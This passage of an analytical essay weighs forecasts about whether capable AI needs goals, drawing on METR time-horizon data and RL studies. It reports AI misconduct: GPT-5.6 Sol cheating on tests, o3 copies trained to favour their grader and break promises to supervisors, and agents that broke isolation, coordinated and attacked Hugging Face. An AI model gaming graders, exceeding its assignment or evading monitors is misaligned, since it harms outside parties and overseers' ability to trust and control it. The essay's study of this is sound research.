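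Another commenter replied that the answer depends on which parts count as the system. The language model alone may contain nothing that resembles a goal, but the model combined with the program that repeatedly prompts it and the tools that carry out its answers returns to its target whenever it meets an obstacle. The people affected by the laboratory's work have little reason to care which part makes it persist. The commenter also expected developers to give such systems more and more freedom to act, because a system that deals with obstacles itself is more efficient.

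The reply defends Soares's first claim but makes it nearly true by definition, because any arrangement that finishes a long task despite setbacks must include something that kept going back to it. A critic in the same discussion raised a similar objection about chess. A chess program plans many moves ahead, yet does nothing if its opponent knocks over the board. If that counts as wanting to win, then we can predict little about how a system behaves in the real world from the fact that it wants something. Soares had already mentioned chess as a small amount of wanting. He thought the difference was one of degree, since the program does overcome its opponent's moves, which are the only obstacles it can perceive.

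The second claim fails even if we consider the whole system. If the goal is in the prompt, the user can replace it by editing a line. OpenAI's staff, for example, could set some agents to prove that a fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Soares's argument requires models in such loops to pursue targets that the prompt did not give them.

### A forecast about novels

One commenter thought the argument should come with a test and proposed one. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that win at least half of their comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be readers who don't know which book is which, or language models that agree with human readers at least 70% of the time. If this happened, the commenter was 85% confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it:

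0.70 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60

On this view, there is a 60% chance of getting human-quality novels from a system that hardly wants anything. Most of the agency would come from a surrounding program that repeatedly tells the model to plan, criticize, write and summarize.

The forecast cannot be scored because nobody seems to have run the comparison with whole novels by the deadline, and there was no agreed way to measure whether a system is as tool-like as GPT-4. Another commenter had immediately objected that the question of tool-likeness was almost the entire disagreement, and that measuring it would take real scientific progress. The forecaster suggested letting people judge, for instance by polling AI researchers on how much the system seemed to want things.

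A novel is also an odd test of Soares's argument, although he chose a similar example himself. A manuscript changes only when the writer changes it. The hard part is remembering what was set up and resolving it 300 pages later, and a program that keeps an outline and a list of loose ends could help a great deal with that. A win for the AI would have shown that it can stay coherent over a long text, but much less about how it responds when outside events upset a plan.

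### How long the tasks have become

Software projects do have setbacks, and they are where researchers have measured long tasks most carefully. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, noted in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. It therefore rates tasks by length and asks how long a task can be before an agent fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

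- Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two.
- An agent attempts every task six times.
- METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through one half.

In a simplified form, the curve is:

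chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Tasks near the horizon's length also don't all have an even chance of being solved. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between one and a half and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none.

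| Model | Date of the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours, if cheating counts as failure |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The growth surprised even specialists. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, she considered this much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The last figure in the table comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites a report in The Information for both that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon doubled three times in eleven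 months, from five hours to a 40-hour week, which is close to that pace.

The figures for the best models are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR (2026) noted in March that no task took longer than 30 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated assessment in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

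The rate at which AI time horizons double is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Even so, each doubling doesn't represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

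METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, which most projects lack. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So by late 2026 agents could complete week-long projects alone if someone had defined success exactly, but they were much weaker when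 they had to decide what counted as success.

### Longer tasks and more persistence

A longer time horizon need not mean more persistence. LeCun's argument about errors implies that if an agent never recovers from a mistake, halving its error rate lets it complete about twice as many steps. This doubles its horizon, even though it still gives up at the first obstacle. Something like this probably explains part of the trend toward longer horizons, because METR finds that agents often write code in one go, whereas people work in rounds.

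Everitt and colleagues measure a model's goal-directedness by the share of its skill that it uses. If a model becomes more skilled but still uses the same share, its time horizon grows but it is no more goal-directed. METR's time horizons cannot be used to tell this apart from an increase in persistence. Everitt and colleagues' results also do not cover the reasoning models, whose successors now have the longest horizons.

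Fewer mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because METR's long tasks can't be split into independent short ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where every repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task is a small version of the unruly world Soares describes, and an agent that gives up at the first surprise will fail.

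The behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more direct evidence. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. Its time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not trust any of these estimates. The model evidently kept looking for a way to pass after the intended way proved difficult, and pursued the score more persistently than the task itself.

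Soares's claim that success at long tasks requires persistent pursuit has therefore **held up so far**, if applied to the whole system. As with the large code rewrites, every agent known to have completed such work had a loop that kept it going and a model trained on outcomes. Nobody has shown how much of the persistence has to come from the model.

### Learning to please the grader

An agent can pursue a goal persistently even if all its goals come from its user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training adds a goal that nobody asked for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they looked for signs that a model tries to get a high score from its grader, the program that scores its answers during training. This is hard to observe because graders mostly reward what users and developers want, so a model that aims for a high score usually behaves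 the same as one that aims to help.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, got around this by changing what the model believed. They took saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of its training. They trained one version of a copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, according to which OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second version learned the opposite. Both then wrote ordinary programs, where either kind of quotation mark works:

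gap = share using single marks when the grader prefers them − share using single marks when the leadership prefers them

A model that follows its developers has a negative gap, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap. (For most results the researchers used a version of this formula based on odds, so that shares near 0% or 100% could still register a change.)

Several details of the design rule out simpler explanations. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it, so the documents always put two parties in conflict. They never described how AI systems behave, so the model had no such behavior to imitate. The researchers also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, because models tend to recognize that as a test. In one trial that did put them there, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for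 doing so.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases but had trouble with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four copies from one long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the copies increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, the leadership or an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

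A test of honesty gave the most striking result. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and must then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
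| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite, so the late copy acted against what it believed its developers wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed the same pattern.

This is the best evidence so far against Christiano's assumption that the prompt sets the target. In one transcript, which the researchers picked because it was striking, a user asks for an odd number, but the model disregards the request after seeing a note that the grader rewards even numbers. The tendency to satisfy the grader came from training, and a different request might not remove it. This behavior also fits Christiano's expectation that AI systems would end up wanting reward. Soares had expected a messier set of goals, loosely related to the training.

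This does not show that the copies had goals of their own. The method cannot distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The tasks were also short, and all four copies came from one training run, before any safety training. The study also provides little evidence on whether long tasks *require* reward-seeking, because the later copies had more training of every kind, and skill and reward-seeking could have grown together without depending on each other. A separate experiment suggests that the kind of reward matters. On a short coding test, a model that had learned to cheat on its tests had a gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

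### Agents that left their assigned task

Something similar happened outside a designed experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety organization, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answers.

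Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. A person might have reported the problem and stopped, but these agents spent days looking for another way to get a passing score. They divided the work among themselves and joined the attack after recognizing that it was outside their assignment. OpenAI called one of the models involved the "highly-persistent internal model". This is much stronger evidence of persistent pursuit than anything in METR's timed tasks.

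It is harder to say what goal the agents were ultimately pursuing. The simplest answer is that they were trying to pass the test they had been given, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they would have attacked Hugging Face while doing some other job. This favours Christiano, because the goal came from the assignment. But the assignment was to solve a security problem by a specified route, and the agents abandoned that route while still pursuing the score, so the user only partly controlled their goal. They also put great effort into getting past a check that they believed the scoring program would make but that OpenAI had never built. Their behaviour followed their beliefs about the grader, even false ones, as it did in the late copies of o3.

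Some agents ran experiments that risked their own scores to gain information for the group. This doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own result, unless it expected to benefit from what the others found. The agents could also have been imitating human teamwork, which is common in the text these models learn from. METR's account doesn't establish which explanation is right. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of them. They also studied only agents that had used the message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used it, though many may not have come across it.

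In its earlier report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the incident, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also have caught systematic power-seeking or faked good behaviour. METR also said that a future model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Partly for this reason, Soares's second claim, that success at long tasks brings goals that neither the developers nor the users chose, **cannot be scored**. The agents of 2026 sometimes put a passing score above their instructions, which is a step in that direction, but nobody has yet shown that one of them carries a goal of its own from one job to the next.

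## Why systems trained to predict text got so far

The table lists the main predictions, with the least agentic system known to have done each feat.

| Feat | Prediction and its firmness | Sense of agency | Least agentic system that succeeded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the best humans at chess | Hofstadter, 1979: only a general intelligence with interests of its own could do it. A flat "no" to anything less, though among his speculations | Goals of its own | Deep Blue | Refuted |
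| Strong chess without a search program | No specific forecast, but it follows from the view that hard problems are searches | Internal search | The DeepMind and Leela networks | Refuted for master-level blitz, upheld so far for the very best play |
| Summaries and exams | No known forecast. Addison recalled the expectation in 2023 | Persistent pursuit | Base GPT-3 and base GPT-4 | Never actually claimed |
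| Short programs | No forecast about goals, but most classic methods treated programming as a search | Internal search | Codex | Refuted for an outer search, cannot be scored for a hidden one |
| Large programs | No known forecast | Persistent pursuit | Coding agents in supervised loops | Would be upheld so far |
| Hard theorems | Yudkowsky, 2021: a GPT-like prover needs an outer search framework. Tentative | Internal search | The Olympiad models of 2025 | Partly refuted |
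| Planning | LeCun, Newport and Kambhampati's group, 2024: text predictors cannot plan by themselves. Flat | Internal search | DeepSeek-R1 | Partly refuted |
| Long projects | Soares, 2023: success without wanting would be at least "an extreme surprise" | Persistent pursuit | Agents trained on outcomes | Upheld so far |
| Long projects without unchosen goals | Soares, 2023: success also brings goals that nobody chose. He gave less argument for this | Goals of its own | None established | Cannot be scored |

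The predictions that failed, fully or in part, were all about what a system had to contain, such as interests beyond the chessboard or a program that searches. Engineers can refute such a claim by building a system that performs the feat without that part. Soares's prediction was about behavior, that a system had to keep returning to its target after setbacks. Long projects consist largely of setbacks, so his claim was much harder to refute, and it held up partly because it is nearly true by definition.

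### What the surviving cases have in common

Length alone doesn't separate the tasks these systems can do from the ones they can't. GPT-5 wrote a working plan of 1,729 steps, and versions of GPT-3 summarized whole novels once a fixed program had cut them into passages. In both cases, the text available to the model contained everything it needed for the next step. A long chess game is similar, because the board shows nearly everything that still matters about the last forty moves.

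The novelty of a task explains differences between kinds of model better than it explains which predictions held up. When the words of the block-stacking problems were disguised, GPT-4 failed almost completely, but o1-preview failed much less often. Novelty is less helpful for sorting the predictions, because the clearest case of persistence, the translation of Bun into Rust, needed few new ideas, while chess networks play well in positions nobody has seen before.

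Feedback from the world fits the table best. A chess program can list every legal reply before its opponent moves, and an exam paper doesn't change while the candidate is writing. In the Bun project, nobody could have listed the 16,000 compiler errors before the agents had written the code, so an agent had to read the errors and then fix the code. Contest programming falls in between, because AlphaCode had to run its programs but discarded the ones that failed without trying to fix them.

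The supply of human examples fits the pattern almost as well. People publish finished programs but seldom the failed attempts behind them, so the tasks with the most feedback also tend to have the fewest written examples. Nine rows are too few to separate the two factors. Feedback may matter more, since the model in the terminal experiment described earlier gained more from reward than from copying demonstrations.

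### Shallow patterns

In the 2021 debate, Ngo cited GPT-3 as some evidence that a system can reason without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was complicated, and described it as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". Roughly, a shallow pattern gives the right answer in a narrow range of cases, while a deep one, such as working backwards from a goal, helps with almost any problem. On this explanation, text predictors got so far because they had memorized enough shallow patterns to cover most of what people ask.

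Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", meaning larger networks of the same kind, would not lead to a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI", because GPT-3 was "not agentic" in Ngo's terminology. In his own terms, its training had not reached sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns. But he also conceded that GPT-3 had surprised him by having a simpler design and generalizing more widely than even he had argued years earlier against the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains.

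If a model relies only on shallow patterns, it should fail when a familiar problem takes an unfamiliar form. GPT-4 did fail on the disguised blocks problems, and Codex became much less reliable with every instruction added to a chain. Other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4 did better on the LSAT questions that OpenAI could not find in its training data than on those it found, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led to it.

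The release of GPT-6 Astra doesn't settle Yudkowsky's bet, which was about scale alone, because developers now also train models on outcomes and run them in loops with tools. His suspicion stands if none of these models counts as a true AGI, and if one does, he can reply that the extra training supplied the missing depth. Only a base model as large as the best models of 2026 and trained on nothing but human text could prove him wrong. No developer is known to have published such a test. The closest substitute is to measure how much ability reinforcement learning adds to smaller base models. If it adds little, most of the ability comes from prediction at scale.

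### Borrowed agency

Another explanation builds on Arbital's point that human writing records people working towards goals. A system that predicts such writing well will reproduce the products of that work and may also learn some of the methods.

Gwern, who had argued in 2016 that agents would beat tools, gave a bold version of this view in a later forum exchange. A commenter had said that language models show a surprising lack of agency, and that alignment theorists had never predicted such a gap between intelligence and agency. Gwern replied that the models show an enormous amount of agency, because they are agents trained offline. In offline training, a system learns from a fixed record of what other agents saw and did, without acting itself. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, in which the system copies what the agents did, as a robot might learn to pour tea from recordings of people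 doing it. In Gwern's view, the internet is such a record, and the people who wrote it are the agents.

Gwern pointed out that language models write plans without being asked and can usefully control robots with no further training. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. The commenter accepted that models use the tools they are given but saw no drive to change the world to their liking, writing, "They react to stimuli, then go silent again." The two meant different things by agency. Gwern's examples show that a model can do an agent's work when someone sets it going, while the commenter was looking for persistence and goals of its own, which a model does not necessarily acquire by copying.

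*Simulators*, a 2022 essay published under the name janus, centers on the distinction between the model and the characters that appear in its text. It compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern what all creatures do without having their aims. The same network can write an ambitious schemer in one conversation and a bored clerk in the next. This would explain how Sydney could plead not to be shut down while the underlying model did nothing to prevent it.

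If the account is right, a model's skill should depend on what sort of writer the text so far suggests. Codex did write worse code when the code before it was buggy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example, from a base model with four billion parameters. The model correctly answered 10.0% of 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. When the researchers forced it to begin every answer with the word "Alright", it got 13.2% right. The word contains no mathematics, but it probably signals text in which someone works through a problem. That writer could be another reasoning model, since recent training data can include such models' output.

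Traces of human writers also survive training on outcomes. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model by rewarding correct answers in the required format, without showing it examples of reasoning. While solving problems, the model used the expressions "brain fart", "wing it" and "nailed it". The researchers think it picked these up from internet forums and people's unpolished notes. The reward did not require slang, so the training apparently strengthened a way of thinking aloud that the model had already learned from people.

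### Skills that never needed goals

The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers the simpler explanation that most of these feats never depended on goals. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks training a very large model to predict a fixed collection of data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into ability. He described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a text predictor that had used 99.9% of the computing, plus a light adapter that turned it into a chatbot. He therefore expects tools and agents to specialize, with agents relying on large predictors for most of their intelligence.

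The 99.9% measures computing, though, and a short stage of training can change a model's abilities out of proportion to the computing it uses. The figure also describes a chatbot from before reasoning models, and developers of reasoning models use much more computing for reinforcement learning.

Barak's view and the borrowed-agency view both imply that a base model already has most of the skill. They disagree about whether it has also copied the pursuit of goals. Only evidence from inside the network could show this, and there is little of it so far. Yudkowsky's view implies that training on outcomes should build abilities the base model lacks, so experiments on what reinforcement learning adds can test his view against the other two.

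### Giving a base model more chances

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, letting each try the same problem many times. With a single attempt, the trained models did better, sometimes by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts.

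A made-up example shows how this can happen. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one of them 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but makes the model give up the approach that sometimes solved the other problem:

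| | One attempt, average | 256 attempts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Something similar happened in one of the real training runs, where the model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, and that it could solve almost every competition problem the trained model could.

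A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Imitation, by contrast, could extend the range of problems a model can solve. When a small model learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, it beat its base model at every number of attempts.

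These results are strong evidence that the base models could produce the solutions. They are weaker evidence that the models could use them, because, as with Codex, something else has to pick out the correct attempt. A base model with a checker is a crude search, much like AlphaCode, so the comparison removes training on outcomes but adds search, which is another kind of agency.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents a method that uses no answer key. It favours complete answers to which the base model assigns a high probability. If the model gives an answer the probability *p*, the method is designed to produce it with a probability proportional to p⁴. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first beginning has a single continuation, and that whole answer has a probability of 40%. The second has two continuations, and each of those whole answers has a probability of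 30%. An ordinary sampler picks the second beginning 60% of the time. After the probability of each complete answer is raised to the fourth power, the sampler picks the first beginning 61% of the time, because it leads to the most probable single answer.

No computer can list every possible answer, so the program approximates this. It writes a stretch of text, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it and compares the two versions. It tends to keep the one the model finds more probable, and repeats this ten times before extending the text. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, the results were:

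| | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, favouring likely words one at a time | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Better sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the mathematics test, and most of this came from favouring likely words. It also did better than reinforcement learning on programming, but this is less impressive because the reinforcement learning had rewarded only mathematics. The method used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

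Karan and Du removed training on outcomes but kept a form of internal search. Their program chooses the beginning of a text partly by where it leads, but it searches for probable text and never checks whether the answer is right. The result supports Barak's view of training but is little evidence that a system can do mathematics without search.

### Decisions the base model would not make

The method was much less effective on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried it on AIME problems with newer base models and found no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely next word. Reinforcement learning raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on their 120 problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

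To locate the difference, the researchers ran the base model and the trained model side by side. The base model generated the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Starting with "Alright" accounts for 35% of the gain, so later choices matter more. Using the base model's own most likely token at the positions where the models differed gave an accuracy of only 14.7%.

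The trained model made a few choices that the base model would usually have made differently, and sharpening the base model's own preferences did not reproduce them. Barak could point out that the base model wrote 96% of the text, but that share doesn't measure the trained model's influence. Each token it supplied changed what the base model wrote next, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's usual ones.

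### New skills from reward

All these tests used competition mathematics and similar subjects, which the training text covers thoroughly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted to test a model on something it could not have read about. They invented a programming language based on an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by patterns of coloured tape. In one family of problems, the model must build a factory that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colours. An instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

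Ordinary reward had no effect at first because the model never succeeded. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct, and then the success rate rose sharply.

This is the strongest evidence here that reward can teach a language model something new. Zero successes in 128 attempts makes it less plausible that training only turned rare success into reliable success, though it doesn't prove that a solution was impossible before. In the group's other tests, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but they remained weak on problems that needed a different idea. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

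Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why the studies seem to conflict. They trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The initial training covered problems with two to ten operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning made a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but no more likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. When they rewarded the model for solving problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond its range, success within 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. The model also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

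Reinforcement learning still needs a model to succeed occasionally, so that there is something to reward. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each model performed both operations almost perfectly, but none could combine them on the test problems. After reinforcement learning, two models still scored zero, while the third rose to 48%. Before that training, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, which gave it some correct answers to reinforce. When Qu showed one of the unsuccessful models 100 worked examples of the combined operations, it began solving 6% of the test problems, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%.

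Both effects appeared in the trillion-parameter experiment, one after the other. The share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on single attempts kept improving. Tang and colleagues conclude that knowledge from the initial training sets "a rigid upper bound" on what reward can achieve. This claim goes further than their evidence, which comes from mathematics problems that a model answers without tools or outside feedback.

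Tasks with feedback are the ones where persistence still seems necessary, and Yue and colleagues had suggested that repeated interaction might take models beyond the limits they found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with questions that need two searches, where the result of the first determines what to look for in the second. An example is the nationality of a certain film's director. Each model had 64 attempts at 100 questions, with up to five searches per attempt:

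| Training | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model, which was instruction-tuned | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning on 200 questions | 81 |
| Imitating expert solutions to the same 200 questions | 73 |

The model trained with reward did slightly worse than the starting model on single attempts but pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Its lead over the starting model could be due to chance, since it solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved. Its lead over the model trained by imitation is more convincing, since it solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed and missed only one that the other solved. Zhai and colleagues found that reward had mostly shifted the model towards search strategies it already used, while imitation had replaced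 many of those strategies with a narrow set copied from the experts.

The experiments are evidence that shallow patterns don't fully explain how far these systems got. Base models can produce whole solutions to competition problems, and reinforcement learning often just makes those solutions more frequent. Barak's view fits the results well on material that the training text covers, and borrowed agency helps explain why an opening word or a habit of thinking aloud affects them. Yudkowsky's view fits better where the text gives a model nothing to start from, although even there reinforcement learning has mostly taught narrow skills.

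On long projects, the distinction between making a skill reliable and adding a new one starts to matter less in practice. Errors compound over hundreds of decisions, as in the earlier example of a program with 200 parts, so making each decision somewhat more reliable can turn a project that a base model would almost never finish into one that a developer can reasonably attempt.

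## How far the surprises should shift beliefs about future systems

Someone who found Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars fairly convincing in 2021 might have thought it 60% likely that solving hard problems and pursuing goals share a common core. GPT-4 then passed law-school exams but failed at errands, and three years later agents trained on outcomes were finishing week-long software projects. The person can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far each event should move the 60%, if they can estimate how probable the event was if there is a common core and if there isn't.

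### A worked update

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The calculation is simplest with odds, and a belief of 60% means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability with a common core / probability without one)

Suppose that exam-level ability without much agency had a probability of 0.3 if there is a common core and 0.8 if there isn't. Seeing that ability would then lower the odds of a common core from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.56, which lowers its probability from 60% to 36%.

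GPT-4 could also summarize articles and write short programs, but these feats came from the same model and the same training as its LSAT result. Once people know that GPT-4 can pass the LSAT, a good summary is little surprise, with or without a common core. If each of the other two feats had a probability of 0.9 with a common core and 0.95 without one, the two together would lower the belief only from 36% to 34%. Counting all three feats as separate surprises, and so multiplying the odds by 0.3 / 0.8 three times, would lower it to about 7%.

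The later success of agents trained on outcomes points the other way. It might have had a probability of 0.8 with a common core, because a strong problem-solver should then need little extra training to pursue goals. Without one it might still have had a probability of 0.5, because developers were spending heavily on agents. This raises the belief from 36% to about 47%. The table changes one input at a time:

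| Input | Value used | Alternatives | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 60% | 40% or 80% | 29% or 71% |
| Ability without agency, if there is a common core | 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.6 | 23% or 64% |
| Ability without agency, if there is none | 0.8 | 0.6 or 0.95 | 55% or 43% |
| Success of agents, if there is a common core | 0.8 | 0.6 or 0.95 | 40% or 52% |
| Success of agents, if there is none | 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 60% or 39% |

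The starting belief and the 0.3 matter most. The 0.3 measures how much GPT-4 should have surprised a believer in the common core, and much of the disagreement about updating is over this number. Someone who says the theory was only about much stronger systems would replace it with 0.8. GPT-4 then changes nothing, and the success of agents raises the belief from 60% to 71%. That is legitimate only if the failure of agents would have counted against the theory, and with these numbers it would have lowered the belief to 38%.

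A forecast about future systems can change much less than the belief in a common core that it partly depends on. Suppose future systems trained on outcomes have a 50% chance of acquiring goals that nobody chose if there is a common core, and a 30% chance if there isn't. Someone who is 60% sure of the core should then put the overall chance at 42%, and someone who is 36% sure should put it at 37%. The difference is only five points because, on these assumptions, training on outcomes can produce such goals either way.

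### Gaps in the record

Ideally the 0.3 would come from what people wrote before GPT-4, but few wrote anything so specific. While discussing GPT-3 in 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "Not especially that come to mind?" and added that his model of the future doesn't yield such predictions, apart from rare flashes of predictability. This is a reasonable position, but it leaves no way to check afterwards how improbable a system like GPT-4 was under his theory.

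Yudkowsky gave more credit to Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for Amodei's view because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction, but he wasn't persuaded that a much larger GPT would perform as well as a human. Ngo recalled three years later that Christiano had been optimistic about language in the summer of 2018, but didn't know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had progressed by then. Christiano's forecast deserves less credit because he may already have seen early results, though Ngo's recollection doesn't show whether he had.

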